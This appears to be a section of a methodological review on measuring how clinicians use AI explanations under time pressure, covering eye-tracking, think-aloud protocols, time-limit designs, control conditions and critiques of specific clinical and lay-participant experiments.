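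According to the 2024 preprint by Chanda and colleagues, the round with explanations always came second, at least two weeks after the first, with the same images in the same order. The dermatologists probably remembered few of the images, but they had already practised the task, which could account for some of the 2.8-point gain. If half of them had started with the explained round, the researchers could have separated the effect of practice from that of the explanations. The dermatologists also had no time limit for each image.

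Fixation counts depend heavily on the equipment. Of the 76 dermatologists, 51 used a webcam and 25 a dedicated eye-tracker. When they agreed with an unexplained diagnosis, the webcam recorded 8.2 fixations per case and the eye-tracker 19.4. Researchers can compare conditions measured with the same equipment, but counts from different studies are hardly comparable.

### Looking back at the patient's data

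Reading an explanation may leave less time for looking at the evidence. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice lowered the median share of fixations on the shift plan from 71.2% to 63.5%. The paper suggests that people had less need to check the plan by eye, but the share would also have fallen if the explanations had distracted them from a check they still needed to make.

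An explanation can instead lead people to recheck the evidence. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (Han, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 56 medical students and doctors judged whether chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. Everyone received the same AI advice, which was wrong in 6 of 24 cases. Half the participants could also click to open a card that named a region of the X-ray and the signs to look for there.

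When the advice was wrong, people with access to the card moved their gaze between the advice and the X-ray 8.52 times per case, compared with 6.04 times for people without it. They looked at the X-ray for 5.12 seconds instead of 4.26, although the share of their decision time spent on it hardly changed. They correctly rejected the wrong advice 56.5% of the time, compared with 51.2%, but Han and colleagues do not count this as an improvement in diagnosis. The card therefore had a much clearer effect on gaze than on decisions. Han and colleagues also caution that frequent switching can reflect uncertainty or a demanding interface as well as checking.

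### Clicks, time on screen and recordings

Software can record clicks and pointer movements without special equipment. A click on a "View evidence" button shows when someone opened the explanation, but not whether they read it. If the explanation is always visible, there is no such click to record. Putting it behind a button changes what the researchers are testing, because a rushed doctor may skip the extra step.

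Counting clicks can also make comparisons between groups unfair. Han's team counted a case as checked if the person zoomed in on the X-ray or opened the evidence card. Only one group had a card to open, so its cases had an extra way to count as checked. The team therefore treated this measure as exploratory and based its main conclusions on gaze.

Time on screen is how long the software displayed the explanation. It is an upper limit on reading time, and the actual reading time may be much shorter if the clinician spent most of that period at the bedside. Hovering is better evidence when an item's details appear only while the pointer is over it, but the pointer may just be resting there.

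Screen recordings preserve the whole sequence of actions without slowing the clinician, but researchers must review the footage afterward. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) studied 16 clinicians in nephrology (kidney medicine) and obstetrics. The system charts a patient's risk over time, lists the influential factors and gives a summary written by a language model. Each clinician assessed five cases with the system and five with an ordinary record. Only 12 clinicians, nine senior and three junior, had usable recordings, because some did not consent to recording and some data were incomplete.

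| Mean count of each action | Senior (9) | Junior (3) |
|---|---|---|
| Paging through the list of factors | 2.04 | 0.93 |
| Hovering over points on the risk curve | 2.13 | 0.60 |
| Moving between past trends and current status | 1.69 | 0.40 |

The paper concludes that senior clinicians were testing the AI's reasoning, while juniors used its output to structure their own analysis. The recordings alone can't establish this. Several clinicians called the risk chart messy or overwhelming when it showed many indicators at once, so some of the hovering may have been an effort to read it. Three juniors are also too few to represent junior clinicians.

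Clinicians spent a similar time on each case with the system (118 seconds) and without it (113 seconds). Seniors were somewhat slower with it and juniors faster, but neither difference was clear. The researchers could compare accuracy for only eight participants, who were right in 72.5% of cases with the system and 62.5% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. No clinician saw the predictions without the explanations, so even a complete set of recordings would not have shown what the explanations added.

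### Thinking aloud

In a think-aloud session, clinicians say what they are thinking as they work. *Examining explainable clinical decision support systems with think aloud protocols* (Anjara, Janik and colleagues, 2023) used this method with ten oncologists and a system that predicts whether lung cancer will return. The researchers avoided explicit prompts so that the oncologists would themselves raise whatever affected how credible they found the system. A doctor looking at the sepsis alert might say, "That lactate could be from the seizure," whereas an eye-tracker would record only that she had looked at the word "lactate". Thinking aloud misses judgements that are too quick or automatic to put into words, and the transcripts are hard to quantify.

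Researchers disagree about how much thinking aloud changes a task. *A think-aloud study to inform the design of radiograph interpretation practice* cites evidence that people are as accurate when thinking aloud as when working silently. Nagendran and colleagues warn that it can change how people approach a task and add to their mental load. Even if it doesn't affect accuracy when people have plenty of time, it uses up some of their time when they have a deadline. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, the researcher stepped in only if a clinician stayed silent for about 10 seconds, which is as long as the whole countdown in Rosbach and colleagues' pathology experiment.

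Thinking aloud works better in unhurried sessions before the main experiment, where it can reveal misunderstandings that researchers can look for later. For *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, 25 doctors training in intensive care each thought aloud through four cases in a session of 30 to 45 minutes. In an experiment with a deadline, researchers could instead replay the screen recording afterwards and ask the doctor to comment on it. This would not slow the decision, but the doctor might invent reasons while watching.

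### Recall questions and changes of mind

Researchers can also hide the screen after a decision and ask which factors were on the list. A correct answer suggests that the doctor read the list, but lactate is an easy guess for any sepsis alert. If 70% of doctors who saw the list say that lactate was on it, and so do 60% of doctors who saw only the score, the list accounts for about 10 percentage points. An unexpected factor makes a better question because fewer doctors will guess it. Doctors may also use a factor and forget it a minute later. Researchers should save the recall question for the last case, because doctors may start memorising the lists once they have been asked.

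*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) measured how explanations changed clinicians' thinking about a patient, without relying on their opinions of the explanations. Nurses and doctors saw a high-risk patient's data and ranked the five features that best indicated the danger. They then saw three types of explanation, one at a time, and could revise the ranking after each.

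However, a new ranking doesn't necessarily lead to a new treatment, and the survey included an explicit prompt to reconsider, unlike an alert on a ward. Participants also took an average of 48 minutes to complete the survey's five cases, and only 39 of the 62 people who started it finished.

### Why preference is weak evidence

Asking clinicians after a decision whether they used an explanation is easy and doesn't slow the decision. But people often don't know what influenced them. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes research by Prinster and colleagues in which the format of an explanation affected how much radiologists relied on AI advice, largely without their awareness. It also cites work by Gaube and colleagues showing that clinicians may express scepticism about AI advice and follow it anyway.

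Preferences are even less direct evidence of behaviour. In an earlier survey of 170 physicians by Diprose and colleagues, 88% preferred explained outputs to unexplained ones. *I don't think people are ready to trust these algorithms* describes how the physicians considered a hypothetical risk calculator for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, and reported what they intended to do. The explanation method they saw made no clear difference to their intentions. They might have acted differently when treating a real patient under time pressure.

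*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* points out that the survey also never asked the physicians to weigh explainability against accuracy. Nearly anyone would accept more information without giving anything up. It would be more informative to ask emergency doctors whether the list of factors is worth ten seconds per patient.

Self-report is more useful for finding problems with a design. Clinicians in workshops for *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) found explanation charts potentially confusing and time-consuming in a fast-paced setting, especially when they had to work out how several features combined to produce a diagnosis. With eye-tracking data, researchers might have mistaken this difficulty for keen interest.

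### Looking and using

An explanation can change a decision after a single brief look. An experienced doctor may need only a glance at the word "lactate" to remember the convulsion and order a repeat test. In Chanda and colleagues' study, more experienced dermatologists made fewer fixations. The correlation between experience and number of fixations was −0.61 when they had explanations and used the dedicated tracker. A researcher who counted an explanation as used only after a minimum gaze time would tend to miss experts who had used it.

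An explanation can affect a clinician's decision even if the clinician never fixates on it. A nurse might read the factors aloud, or a doctor might notice out of the corner of their eye that the alert comes with reasons and trust the number more.

Clinicians can also look at an explanation without using it, and a long look may only mean that the explanation is hard to understand. *Clinicians' Visual Attention During Suicide Screening Encounters* notes that longer or more frequent fixations on a screen of the health record can reflect high mental demands. If a deadline cuts the time doctors spend looking at an explanation from six seconds to two, they may have missed its point or skipped the parts they didn't need.

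### Combining process measures with a randomised comparison

Researchers should use the randomised comparison to judge whether the explanation affected decisions, and process measures to investigate how. They should record the groups with and without the explanation using the same equipment, so that any effect of being watched applies equally. They should compare everyone in one group with everyone in the other, including clinicians who never looked at the explanation.

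Comparing cases in which doctors looked at the explanation with cases in which they did not is misleading, because doctors choose when to look. Suppose doctors see 100 easy and 100 hard cases. With advice alone, they decide correctly in 90% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones. Looking at the explanation raises each rate by 5 percentage points, and doctors look in 20 easy cases and 80 hard ones. They would then be correct in 71% of the cases in which they looked and 84% of those in which they did not, even though looking helped in both kinds of case.

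| | Cases | Correct decisions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 200 | 150 | 75% |
| Advice plus explanation, all cases | 200 | 155 | 77.5% |
| Explanation group, doctor looked | 100 | 71 | 71% |
| Explanation group, doctor did not look | 100 | 84 | 84% |

Within the explanation group, looking at the explanation appears to lower accuracy by 13 points, because doctors looked mostly when cases were hard. Comparing the randomised groups correctly shows a benefit of 2.5 points.

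The share of cases in which doctors looked can then help to interpret that benefit. If an explanation can affect a decision only when the doctor looks at it,

average effect where doctors looked = difference between the randomised groups / share of cases in which they looked

Dividing the 2.5-point difference by 0.5 gives 5 points. If the tracker had missed half of the looks, the divisor would fall to 0.25 and the result would be 10 points. The calculation also fails if just being shown an explanation makes doctors trust the advice more, so researchers should report the 2.5-point difference first.

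Gaze data are most useful when the difference between the randomised groups is close to zero. If doctors looked at the list in only 5% of cases, the trial has hardly tested its contents, and the researchers should first find out whether doctors read a more prominent display in the time available. If doctors looked in 90% of cases, the researchers should check whether the rates of following correct and wrong advice both changed in ways that cancelled out. If neither rate changed and the estimates are precise, a more prominent display is unlikely to help.

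## Creating time pressure in an experiment

How much of an explanation clinicians take in depends partly on the kind of time pressure they are under. A countdown, a full waiting room and a question from a nurse all leave a doctor less time, but they affect her differently. Researchers can imitate each of them in an experiment.

| Method | Real situation it resembles | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
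| Limit for each case | A treatment window that is about to close | Clinicians can't save time on an easy patient for a hard one |
| Limit for the session | A queue of patients near the end of a shift | The pressure is uneven, and slow clinicians see fewer cases |
| Visible countdown | A waiting-time target on the department's screen | The clock itself attracts attention |
| Second task | Watching a deteriorating patient while reading the alert | Clinicians can cope by neglecting the second task |
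| Interruptions | A nurse asking for an order on another patient | The effect depends on the moment of the interruption |
| Reward for speed | A productivity target | Clinicians choose how much to hurry |

A time limit for each case can be hard or soft. In Rosbach and colleagues' pathology experiment, the software restricted what experts could do after 10 seconds. Swaroop and colleagues recommended 60 seconds per puzzle but let people continue after that, with the timer turning red and counting into negative numbers. A hard limit suits decisions that the clinician will soon lose the chance to make, and a soft limit is more like a hospital target. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) restricted decision time to imitate the urgency of trauma care.

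A session limit is closer to most hospital work. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that pathologists usually hurry because they have many specimens to assess, and that a countdown on each image may not produce the same behaviour. Under a session limit, a doctor who spends ten seconds on one patient's list of factors has ten seconds less for the other patients, as she would on a real shift. But people may relax at the start and rush at the end. Swaroop and colleagues also had a session clock, and added the 60-second timer to keep the pressure even.

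Combining a time limit, a visible countdown and a bonus can hurry people who have enough time. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024), people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. On some reviews, they earned a bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. They averaged about 20 seconds on these reviews and 30 seconds on the others, so they hurried more than the limit required, and their accuracy fell slightly. One participant reported simply going with the AI's decision on the timed reviews. Because the limit, countdown and bonus were used together, the experiment can't show which made people rush. Rewarding only correct answers was sensible, since people could otherwise have earned the bonus by clicking at random.

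A second task takes up attention as well as time. A doctor might have to respond to the sepsis alert while calling out whenever another patient's oxygen level drops below 90%. The list of factors behind the alert could be on her screen for a full minute without her taking it in. Researchers need to score the oxygen monitoring too, in case she copes by ignoring the other patient.

Researchers who use interruptions have to decide whether the case clock stops during them. A nurse's 15-second question makes the doctor lose her train of thought, and if the clock keeps running, she also has 15 fewer seconds for the case. The interruption should come at the same point in every group, such as five seconds after the advice appears.

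### Setting the limit

A time limit creates pressure only if clinicians would otherwise have taken longer. Researchers should therefore begin by timing decisions without a limit, using the finished screen and clinicians and cases like those in the main experiment. They can then set the limit at a chosen percentile of those times. Half of the untimed decisions would have exceeded a limit set at the median, and three-quarters would have exceeded one set at the 25th percentile.

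Suppose 20 emergency doctors each respond to ten sepsis alerts with no limit, five with the list of factors and five without it. These are their invented decision times:

| Untimed decisions | Advice alone | Advice plus explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 14 s | 19 s |
| Median | 20 s | 27 s |
| 75th percentile | 31 s | 42 s |

The researchers might choose 20 seconds, the median time with advice alone, and apply it to both groups. If they gave each group its own median, doctors with the list would get seven extra seconds, and any improvement might come from the extra time. A single limit puts doctors under more pressure on hard cases than on easy ones. Researchers could instead give each case its own limit, but doctors might then guess from a longer limit that the case was difficult.

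The next step is to try the limit on a new group of doctors. It creates time pressure if they decide clearly faster than the untimed group did. In this example, the limit would be usable if, say, the median times fell to 14 seconds with advice alone and 16 seconds with the list, and doctors missed the deadline in 5% and 9% of cases. If the times hardly changed, the limit would be too loose. If doctors missed 40% of the deadlines, the result would depend largely on how the researchers scored missing answers.

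In the main experiment, researchers should record missed deadlines separately for each group, because the explanation may cause some of them. They should also ask doctors after each block of cases how rushed they felt, perhaps on a scale from 0 to 10, since an experienced doctor may work quickly without feeling rushed and an anxious one may feel rushed with plenty of time left. If doctors with a deadline neither felt more rushed nor decided faster, the experiment did not create time pressure, and researchers can't use its results to draw conclusions about hurried clinicians.

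Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, set limits of 10, 15, 20 and 25 seconds after a shorter version of their study suggested that these ranged from just enough time to plenty. Afterwards, 15 of the 47 participants said they had frequently used all the time available, 24 occasionally, and 8 rarely or never. The question asked about all four limits together, so the answers don't show which limits put people under pressure.

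A time limit can also be too short. In *The PERFORM Study*, trainee doctors answered 73.2% of obstetrics and gynaecology scenarios correctly with unlimited time and 49.6% under time constraints. If a limit disrupts clinicians' thinking that badly, an explanation that would help under milder pressure may make no difference.

### How long the explanation takes to read

To interpret a result under a 20-second limit, researchers need to know how long the explanation takes to read. If the explanation takes six seconds, a doctor who reads it has 14 seconds left to consider the patient. If it takes 25 seconds, the experiment tests an explanation that doctors don't have time to finish.

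Comparing total decision times does not show how long clinicians spend reading the explanation. In the invented figures, the list adds seven seconds to the median, but clinicians might spend ten seconds reading it and save three seconds of thought. The effect can also differ between decisions. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* reports how long clinicians took with a model's score alone and with an explanation added.

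| Median time per case | Score alone | Score plus explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician agreed with the model | 48 s | 38 s |
| Clinician disagreed | 61 s | 84 s |

The difference between 61 and 84 seconds could be due to chance, and the explained cases always came last, so practice may have made those decisions faster. Even so, a 60-second limit on the explained cases would have cut short more than half of the disagreements and fewer than half of the agreements. A deadline may therefore interfere most when a clinician is about to reject wrong advice.

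A more direct method is to show the explanation by itself in a separate session and time how long clinicians take to answer a question about it, such as which factor raised the risk most. Researchers should do this with every format they plan to test. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 people predicted whether students would drop out of university. After seeing the AI's advice, they took 1.9 times as long to make a final decision with highlighted data as with no explanation, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart, and 4.0 times as long with text. All three formats contained the same kind of information, but the bar chart and text were tested in a second round with a different AI system, which may account for part of the difference. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, the format also affected how long 22 clinicians took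 to diagnose lung disease, but had no detectable effect on their accuracy.

People may not read an explanation even when they have time to. Spillner and colleagues set no time limit, yet people spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases. In one task, the researchers hid an instruction inside the explanation as an attention test, and 87% of the people who saw it failed.

The clock should start for every participant when the case and the advice are available, even if an explanation is still appearing. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) showed explanations word by word and timed responses from the moment the last word appeared. People could read while the text was appearing, so some of their reading time was not counted. In an experiment with a deadline, this would give the group with explanations more time than the group without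 them.

### Cutting time before or after the advice

Rastogi and colleagues showed people the AI's advice from the start. The 47 participants, recruited online, predicted whether students would pass a class. They saw ten facts about each student and the AI's prediction, with no explanation. In 8 of the 36 test cases, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction. People rejected these wrong predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. Fitting a line to the results from all four time limits gave an estimated increase of about 15 percentage points (interval about 1.5 to 27), so more time probably helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

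The researchers told participants that the AI was 85% accurate, although only 58% of the predictions in the test were correct. Participants also had to wait for the full time to run out before moving on, so they gained nothing by answering early. A doctor with patients waiting has a reason to decide quickly, and might not use the extra 15 seconds.

In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) separately varied how long people had to give a first answer, before seeing the AI's suggestion, and how long they had to make a final decision after seeing it. People were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer for the final decision. The effect of the time limit on the first answer depended on whether the task was spatial reasoning or estimating a count.

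Less time made people follow the AI more in Rastogi's experiment and less in Cao's. A plausible reason is that changing an answer takes time, so hurried people keep the one they already have. That answer is the AI's if the advice comes first, and their own if they have already committed to one. The tasks also differed, so this explanation needs a direct test.

The timing of the limit also determines what an experiment can show about explanations. Suppose a doctor has only a few seconds with the patient's record before the sepsis alert appears, and then as long as she likes. She can read the whole list, but she may not know about the convulsion that would cast doubt on it. If the limit instead starts when the alert appears, she may know about the convulsion but have no time to connect it with the lactate. To test whether clinicians use an explanation they have little time to read, researchers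 should limit the time after the advice appears. They should also leave out the first judgement if clinicians rarely make one before an alert in practice.

### Advice before or after a first answer

Swaroop and colleagues varied when the AI's advice appeared within one task. In each puzzle, people chose a medicine for a sick alien by applying a set of rules to its symptoms. Some saw the AI's recommendation and explanation with the puzzle, and others saw them only after giving a first answer. The explanation named an intermediate symptom that led to the recommended medicine, and people could check it quickly against the rules. In the second experiment, each of the 316 people had timers either throughout or not at all. Over-reliance here means choosing the recommended medicine when it was wrong or second-best.

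| | Over-reliance, no timers | Over-reliance, timers | Time per puzzle, no timers | Time per puzzle, timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help before deciding | 41% | 59% | 76 s | 41 s |
| Help after a first answer | 36% | 44% | 79 s | 55 s |
| No help | – | – | 86 s | 44 s |

Timers raised over-reliance by 18 percentage points when people got help first, an increase that is unlikely to be due to chance. They raised it by only 8 points when people got help after giving a first answer. The 10-point difference between these increases has a standard error of about 9 points, based on the paper's standard errors, so it is uncertain whether asking for a first answer protects hurried people from over-reliance. Showing help first also had an advantage under time pressure, because people answered faster with similar accuracy.

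Swaroop and colleagues showed every recommendation with an explanation, and they ask whether recommendations alone would give similar results. Their participants were also lay people solving puzzles with all the relevant information on the screen, whereas doctors have to draw on their knowledge of medicine and the patient.

### Why switching between timed and untimed work causes trouble

In Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment, 159 people each alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Comparing people with themselves usually makes an experiment more precise, because differences in ability cancel out. But in this experiment, people who had worked with timers kept working quickly after the timers disappeared. When help was shown first, over-reliance on it was 51% without timers and 56% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

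| Help before deciding | Time per puzzle, no timers | Time per puzzle, timers |
|---|---|---|
| Same people switched (first experiment) | 48 s | 39 s |
| Separate groups (second experiment) | 76 s | 41 s |

The timed results are almost the same in both experiments. The untimed results differ because people who had already been hurried did most of the untimed work in the first experiment. Practice probably doesn't fully explain the difference, since people in the second experiment also worked for 20 minutes and still averaged 76 seconds without timers.

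A carry-over effect occurs when one condition changes how people behave in the next. Randomising the order doesn't remove it, because clinicians who start with the deadline still keep their hurried habits in the untimed cases, which makes the measured effect of the deadline too small. Assigning each clinician to only one time condition avoids the problem but requires more clinicians.

The effects of explanations can carry over too. A doctor who has learned from several explanations that the model depends heavily on lactate may remember this when the next alert has no explanation. In Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment, people without timers relied more on help shown first when they got it on only some puzzles than when they got it on all of them. Switching explanations on and off for the same clinicians may therefore change how they respond to the explanations.

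### Pathology experts with a countdown

Rosbach and colleagues tested time pressure on 28 pathology experts, who each assessed 20 image patches, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI. In each round, they had a 10-second countdown for half of the images. Without AI, their average error rose from 13.6 percentage points to 15.3 with the countdown, which is some evidence that the limit made the task harder. With AI, it rose from 11.7 to 12.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

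The paper concludes that AI support reduced the harm from time pressure, but its direct test found no clear difference in the countdown's effect with and without AI (p = 0.46).

The countdown made the experts rely more on the AI and made the errors in negative consultations larger, but the share of estimates that were negative consultations stayed at about 7%. Each expert switched between timed and untimed images within a round. If experts still felt hurried on the untimed images, the experiment would have underestimated the countdown's effect on reliance.

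The increase in reliance fits the idea that hurried people settle for the answer in front of them. The experts had made their first estimates two weeks earlier, so by the second round the AI's estimate was probably the most readily available. Since the AI display always included explanations, the experiment did not test whether they made any difference.

### Crossing the explanation with the deadline

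To find out whether a deadline changes the effect of an explanation, researchers need to vary both independently. The simplest way is a 2 × 2 design, which randomly assigns clinicians to four groups:

| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | Group A | Group B |
| Advice plus explanation | Group C | Group D |

All four groups get the same cases and the same advice, some of it wrong. Groups C and D also see the model's explanations, and groups B and D work under a deadline. If each letter stands for how often that group follows the advice, D − B is the explanation's effect with a deadline and C − A is its effect without one. The interaction, (D − B) − (C − A), measures how much the deadline changes the explanation's effect. If the deadline only makes everyone follow the advice 6 percentage points more often, B and D both rise by 6 points and the interaction is zero.

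Researchers should calculate the interaction separately for correct and wrong advice. Suppose that the list makes clinicians follow wrong advice 10 percentage points less often without a deadline, but 4 points more often with one. The interaction is then +14 points, and the deadline has turned a helpful explanation into a harmful one. A hospital that only wants to know whether the list helps its hurried doctors could run groups B and D alone, but it would not learn whether a disappointing result came from the deadline or from a list that doesn't help even without one.

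Detecting an interaction takes many participants. If each group has n clinicians and their accuracy scores have a standard deviation of s, then

standard error of D − B = s × √(2/n)

standard error of the interaction = s × √(4/n)

Suppose s is 12 percentage points and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect at the usual 5% significance level. They need about 180 clinicians to detect an effect of that size in D − B (90 in each of two groups) and about 720 to detect an interaction of the same size (180 in each of four groups). With only 160 clinicians, the 95% interval around the interaction would extend about 7 points either way. Giving each clinician more cases reduces s, but not below the real spread in ability between clinicians.

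Searches of arXiv and PubMed found no experiment that randomly varies both the explanation and the deadline among clinicians, though one may exist elsewhere. Haduong and Smith's hotel-review experiment used a similar design with 302 lay people. Separate groups saw the AI's advice alone, with influential words highlighted, or with a written explanation from ChatGPT. Each person judged some reviews with the 30-second limit on the bonus and others without it.

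Without the time limit, people with written explanations switched to correct advice more often than people with advice alone, and more often kept a correct first judgement when the advice was wrong. With the limit, both rates fell in the explanation group, and the paper concludes that pressure cancelled out the benefit. The 2 × 2 design is meant to detect this pattern, but the evidence is weak. Each person judged only four timed reviews with correct advice. Since people do little better than chance on this task, each would have made only about two wrong first judgements that the advice could correct. People also switched between timed and untimed reviews, so they may have kept hurrying in the untimed ones. ChatGPT wrote the explanations to justify whichever label the researchers gave it, so they contained no information about how the model reached its prediction.

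## Testing explanations on written cases and images

Many clinicians have taken part in experiments with model explanations, but seldom under time pressure. Researchers usually show them medical images or vignettes, which are written or recorded patient cases. This lets every clinician see the same patient with the same advice, and wrong advice harms nobody. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) covers 31 evaluations of explanations in clinical decision support, most of them small studies of clinicians. The conclusions such a study can support depend mostly on which groups it compares.

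### Four groups to compare

Researchers can add two groups to the comparison between advice alone and advice plus an explanation. One group works without the model, which shows how clinicians decide unaided. The other sees the advice with an uninformative explanation, which looks like the real one and takes as long to read but gives no reason specific to the patient. For the sepsis alert, the three lines of the list might read "uses recent blood results", "uses current vital signs" and "updates every 15 minutes".

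Suppose that these groups decide correctly in the following percentages of cases:

| Group | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No model | 70% |
| Advice alone | 76% |
| Advice plus uninformative explanation | 75% |
| Advice plus real explanation | 79% |

Each comparison between groups then answers a different question.

| Comparison | Difference | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Advice alone − no model | +6 points | The advice |
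| Uninformative explanation − advice alone | −1 point | Having something extra to read, whatever its contents |
| Real explanation − uninformative explanation | +4 points | The reasons themselves |
| Real explanation − advice alone | +3 points | The explanation as a whole |
| Real explanation − no model | +9 points | Advice and explanation together |

A hospital deciding whether to display the list of factors needs the 3-point difference, while a researcher who wants to know whether doctors use the reasons in the list needs the 4-point one. Making the uninformative explanation as long as the real one matters most under time pressure, because reading either leaves less time for the patient. If the uninformative explanation were much shorter, the comparison would reflect both the value of the reasons and the extra time spent reading them.

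A study that compared only "no model" with "explained model" would find a gain of 9 points, but the advice alone would have produced 6 of them. The study could show a gain even if the explanation did harm. If the explanation had lowered accuracy from 76% to 73%, doctors with the explained model would still have been 3 points more accurate than unaided doctors.

The same thing can happen with real data. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with a prediction, and 88.5% with a prediction and highlights on the image. Accuracy was 6.0 points higher with the prediction and highlights than without AI, but the highlights accounted for only 0.8 of those points, which was not a statistically significant improvement over the prediction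 alone.

An uninformative explanation should match the real one in format as well as length. In experiments with lay people and medical students, *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) found that format often mattered more than content for how well people felt they understood an explanation and how much they trusted it. If the real explanation were a paragraph and the uninformative one a bar chart, a preference for text could explain the difference in results.

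Some researchers use a wrong explanation instead. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* shuffled the pairings between patient factors and contributions in 10 cases, and experts checked that the results did not fit any plausible rare patient. Nobody told the clinicians that these explanations were faulty. A doctor who notices that the reasons make no sense may reject good advice, so the real explanation can look helpful only because the wrong one did harm.

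### Choosing the cases

Some of the advice has to be wrong, or the experiment can't show whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice. An accurate explanation can still accompany wrong advice. For example, all three readings listed for the man with the convulsion are true and did raise his score, but the alert may still be a false alarm. Researchers should therefore record, for each case, whether the advice was right and whether the explanation was accurate.

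Researchers also have to decide how often the advice is wrong. If a model errs in 5% of cases, a clinician who reviews 20 cases will see one error on average, too few to learn much from. Adding errors gives better estimates, but clinicians who keep seeing bad advice may become warier than they would be at work. One compromise is to include more errors than usual, report results for correct and wrong advice separately, and weight them by the error rate the hospital expects.

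That rate should come from the kind of patient in the experiment. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) first evaluated a treatment model on the records of 6,928 patients. Its recommendations had a higher estimated value than the original clinicians' decisions overall, but not among patients with abnormal results in many organ systems. Researchers tend to pick difficult cases because easy ones leave little room for improvement, and a model's overall accuracy may be a poor guide to its accuracy on difficult cases.

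The order of the cases can also affect the result. An obvious error in the first case may make clinicians suspicious for the rest of the session, so researchers should randomise where the errors fall. They should also randomise the order of the conditions. In the insulin experiment, clinicians chose a dose unaided, chose again after seeing the AI's dose, and only then saw an explanation. They had already made two decisions about the patient, so the explanation could matter only if it changed their minds.

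### A "rapid triage" experiment that lasted three hours

Laxar and colleagues set a time limit and randomly assigned either advice alone or advice with an explanation. The 32 doctors, 21 of them residents, worked in anaesthesia and intensive care in Vienna. Each read the paper records of 59 real, critically ill ward patients. For each patient, the doctor estimated the chance of survival with intensive care, saw a computed estimate, gave a second estimate, and then chose between intensive care and palliative care.

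The doctors believed they were getting advice from two independent AI systems. Both systems actually showed the same survival probability for a given patient, and differed only in that one added a chart of influential factors. The researchers randomised which system appeared for each doctor and patient, so every doctor saw explanations for about half of the patients.

The median weight of advice was 0.31 with the explanation and 0.35 without it (p = 0.115). Doctors' first estimates were about 16 percentage points from the advice on average, so a difference of 0.04 in weight moves the survival estimate by less than one point. Laxar and colleagues designed the experiment to detect a difference of 0.2, so they could have missed a small effect in either direction.

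The advice itself did influence doctors, who moved their survival estimates a median of 4 percentage points towards it. Their second estimates were closely associated with whom they admitted. In the paper's statistical model, a patient with an estimated survival of about 51% had an even chance of admission to intensive care, while a patient with an estimate 4 points higher had a chance of about 64%.

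Doctors recalled trusting the explaining system more, but the researchers asked them in February 2023, 8 to 14 months after the sessions, and could use only the answers of those who remembered. The delay weakens the evidence, because by then the doctors may have been recalling which system they liked the idea of rather than which one they had trusted.

The researchers also made up the explanation, a chart that mixed true and fictional factors and gave them all random values. The experiment therefore compared advice alone with advice plus a nearly uninformative explanation, and found no sign that the chart made doctors follow the advice more. It can't show how they would have responded to the model's actual reasons. Some doctors questioned particular items on the chart, and their doubts may have offset any reassurance it gave others.

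The paper's title refers to "rapid triage decisions", and its discussion suggests that time stress left doctors little chance to question the advice. Doctors had up to four hours for the whole session, or just over four minutes per patient. The median session took 179 minutes, about three minutes per patient. A quarter of the doctors finished in under two and a half hours, and nobody went over the limit. Doctors spent a median of 198 seconds on the first patient and 152 on the last, and the weight they gave the advice did not change as they sped up.

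Most of the doctors had an hour to spare, though reminders of the limit and four binders of records may well have made them feel hurried. There was no comparison group without a limit, so its effect on their behaviour is unknown. Three minutes is also plenty of time to look at a chart. The result is better evidence about tiring, repetitive work than about the few seconds a doctor may have for an alert.

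### Why two other studies found more influence

Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, found a large effect with the same kind of measure. They recruited health workers online and analysed the answers of 28, of whom 20 were nurses and five were doctors. Each person estimated two patients' chances of soon having a heart attack, seeing only the AI's suggestion for one patient and the suggestion with an explanation for the other. The median weight of advice was 0.31 with the explanation and 0 without it (p = 0.002).

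The figure for explained advice is the same as in Vienna, so the two studies differ on unexplained advice. The Viennese doctors gave it a weight of 0.35, whereas at least half of Panigutti's participants hardly changed their estimates. One likely reason is the form of the advice. In Vienna it was a percentage, which doctors could average with their own. Panigutti's system predicted only that the patient would have a heart attack, which the researchers coded as 100%. A nurse who had estimated 40% may not have known what to do with a bare "yes" until the explanation gave her something to consider.

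The same weight can also correspond to changes of very different sizes. At a weight of 0.31, someone who began at 40% and saw advice coded as 100% would rise 19 points, to about 59%, compared with the typical 4 points in Vienna.

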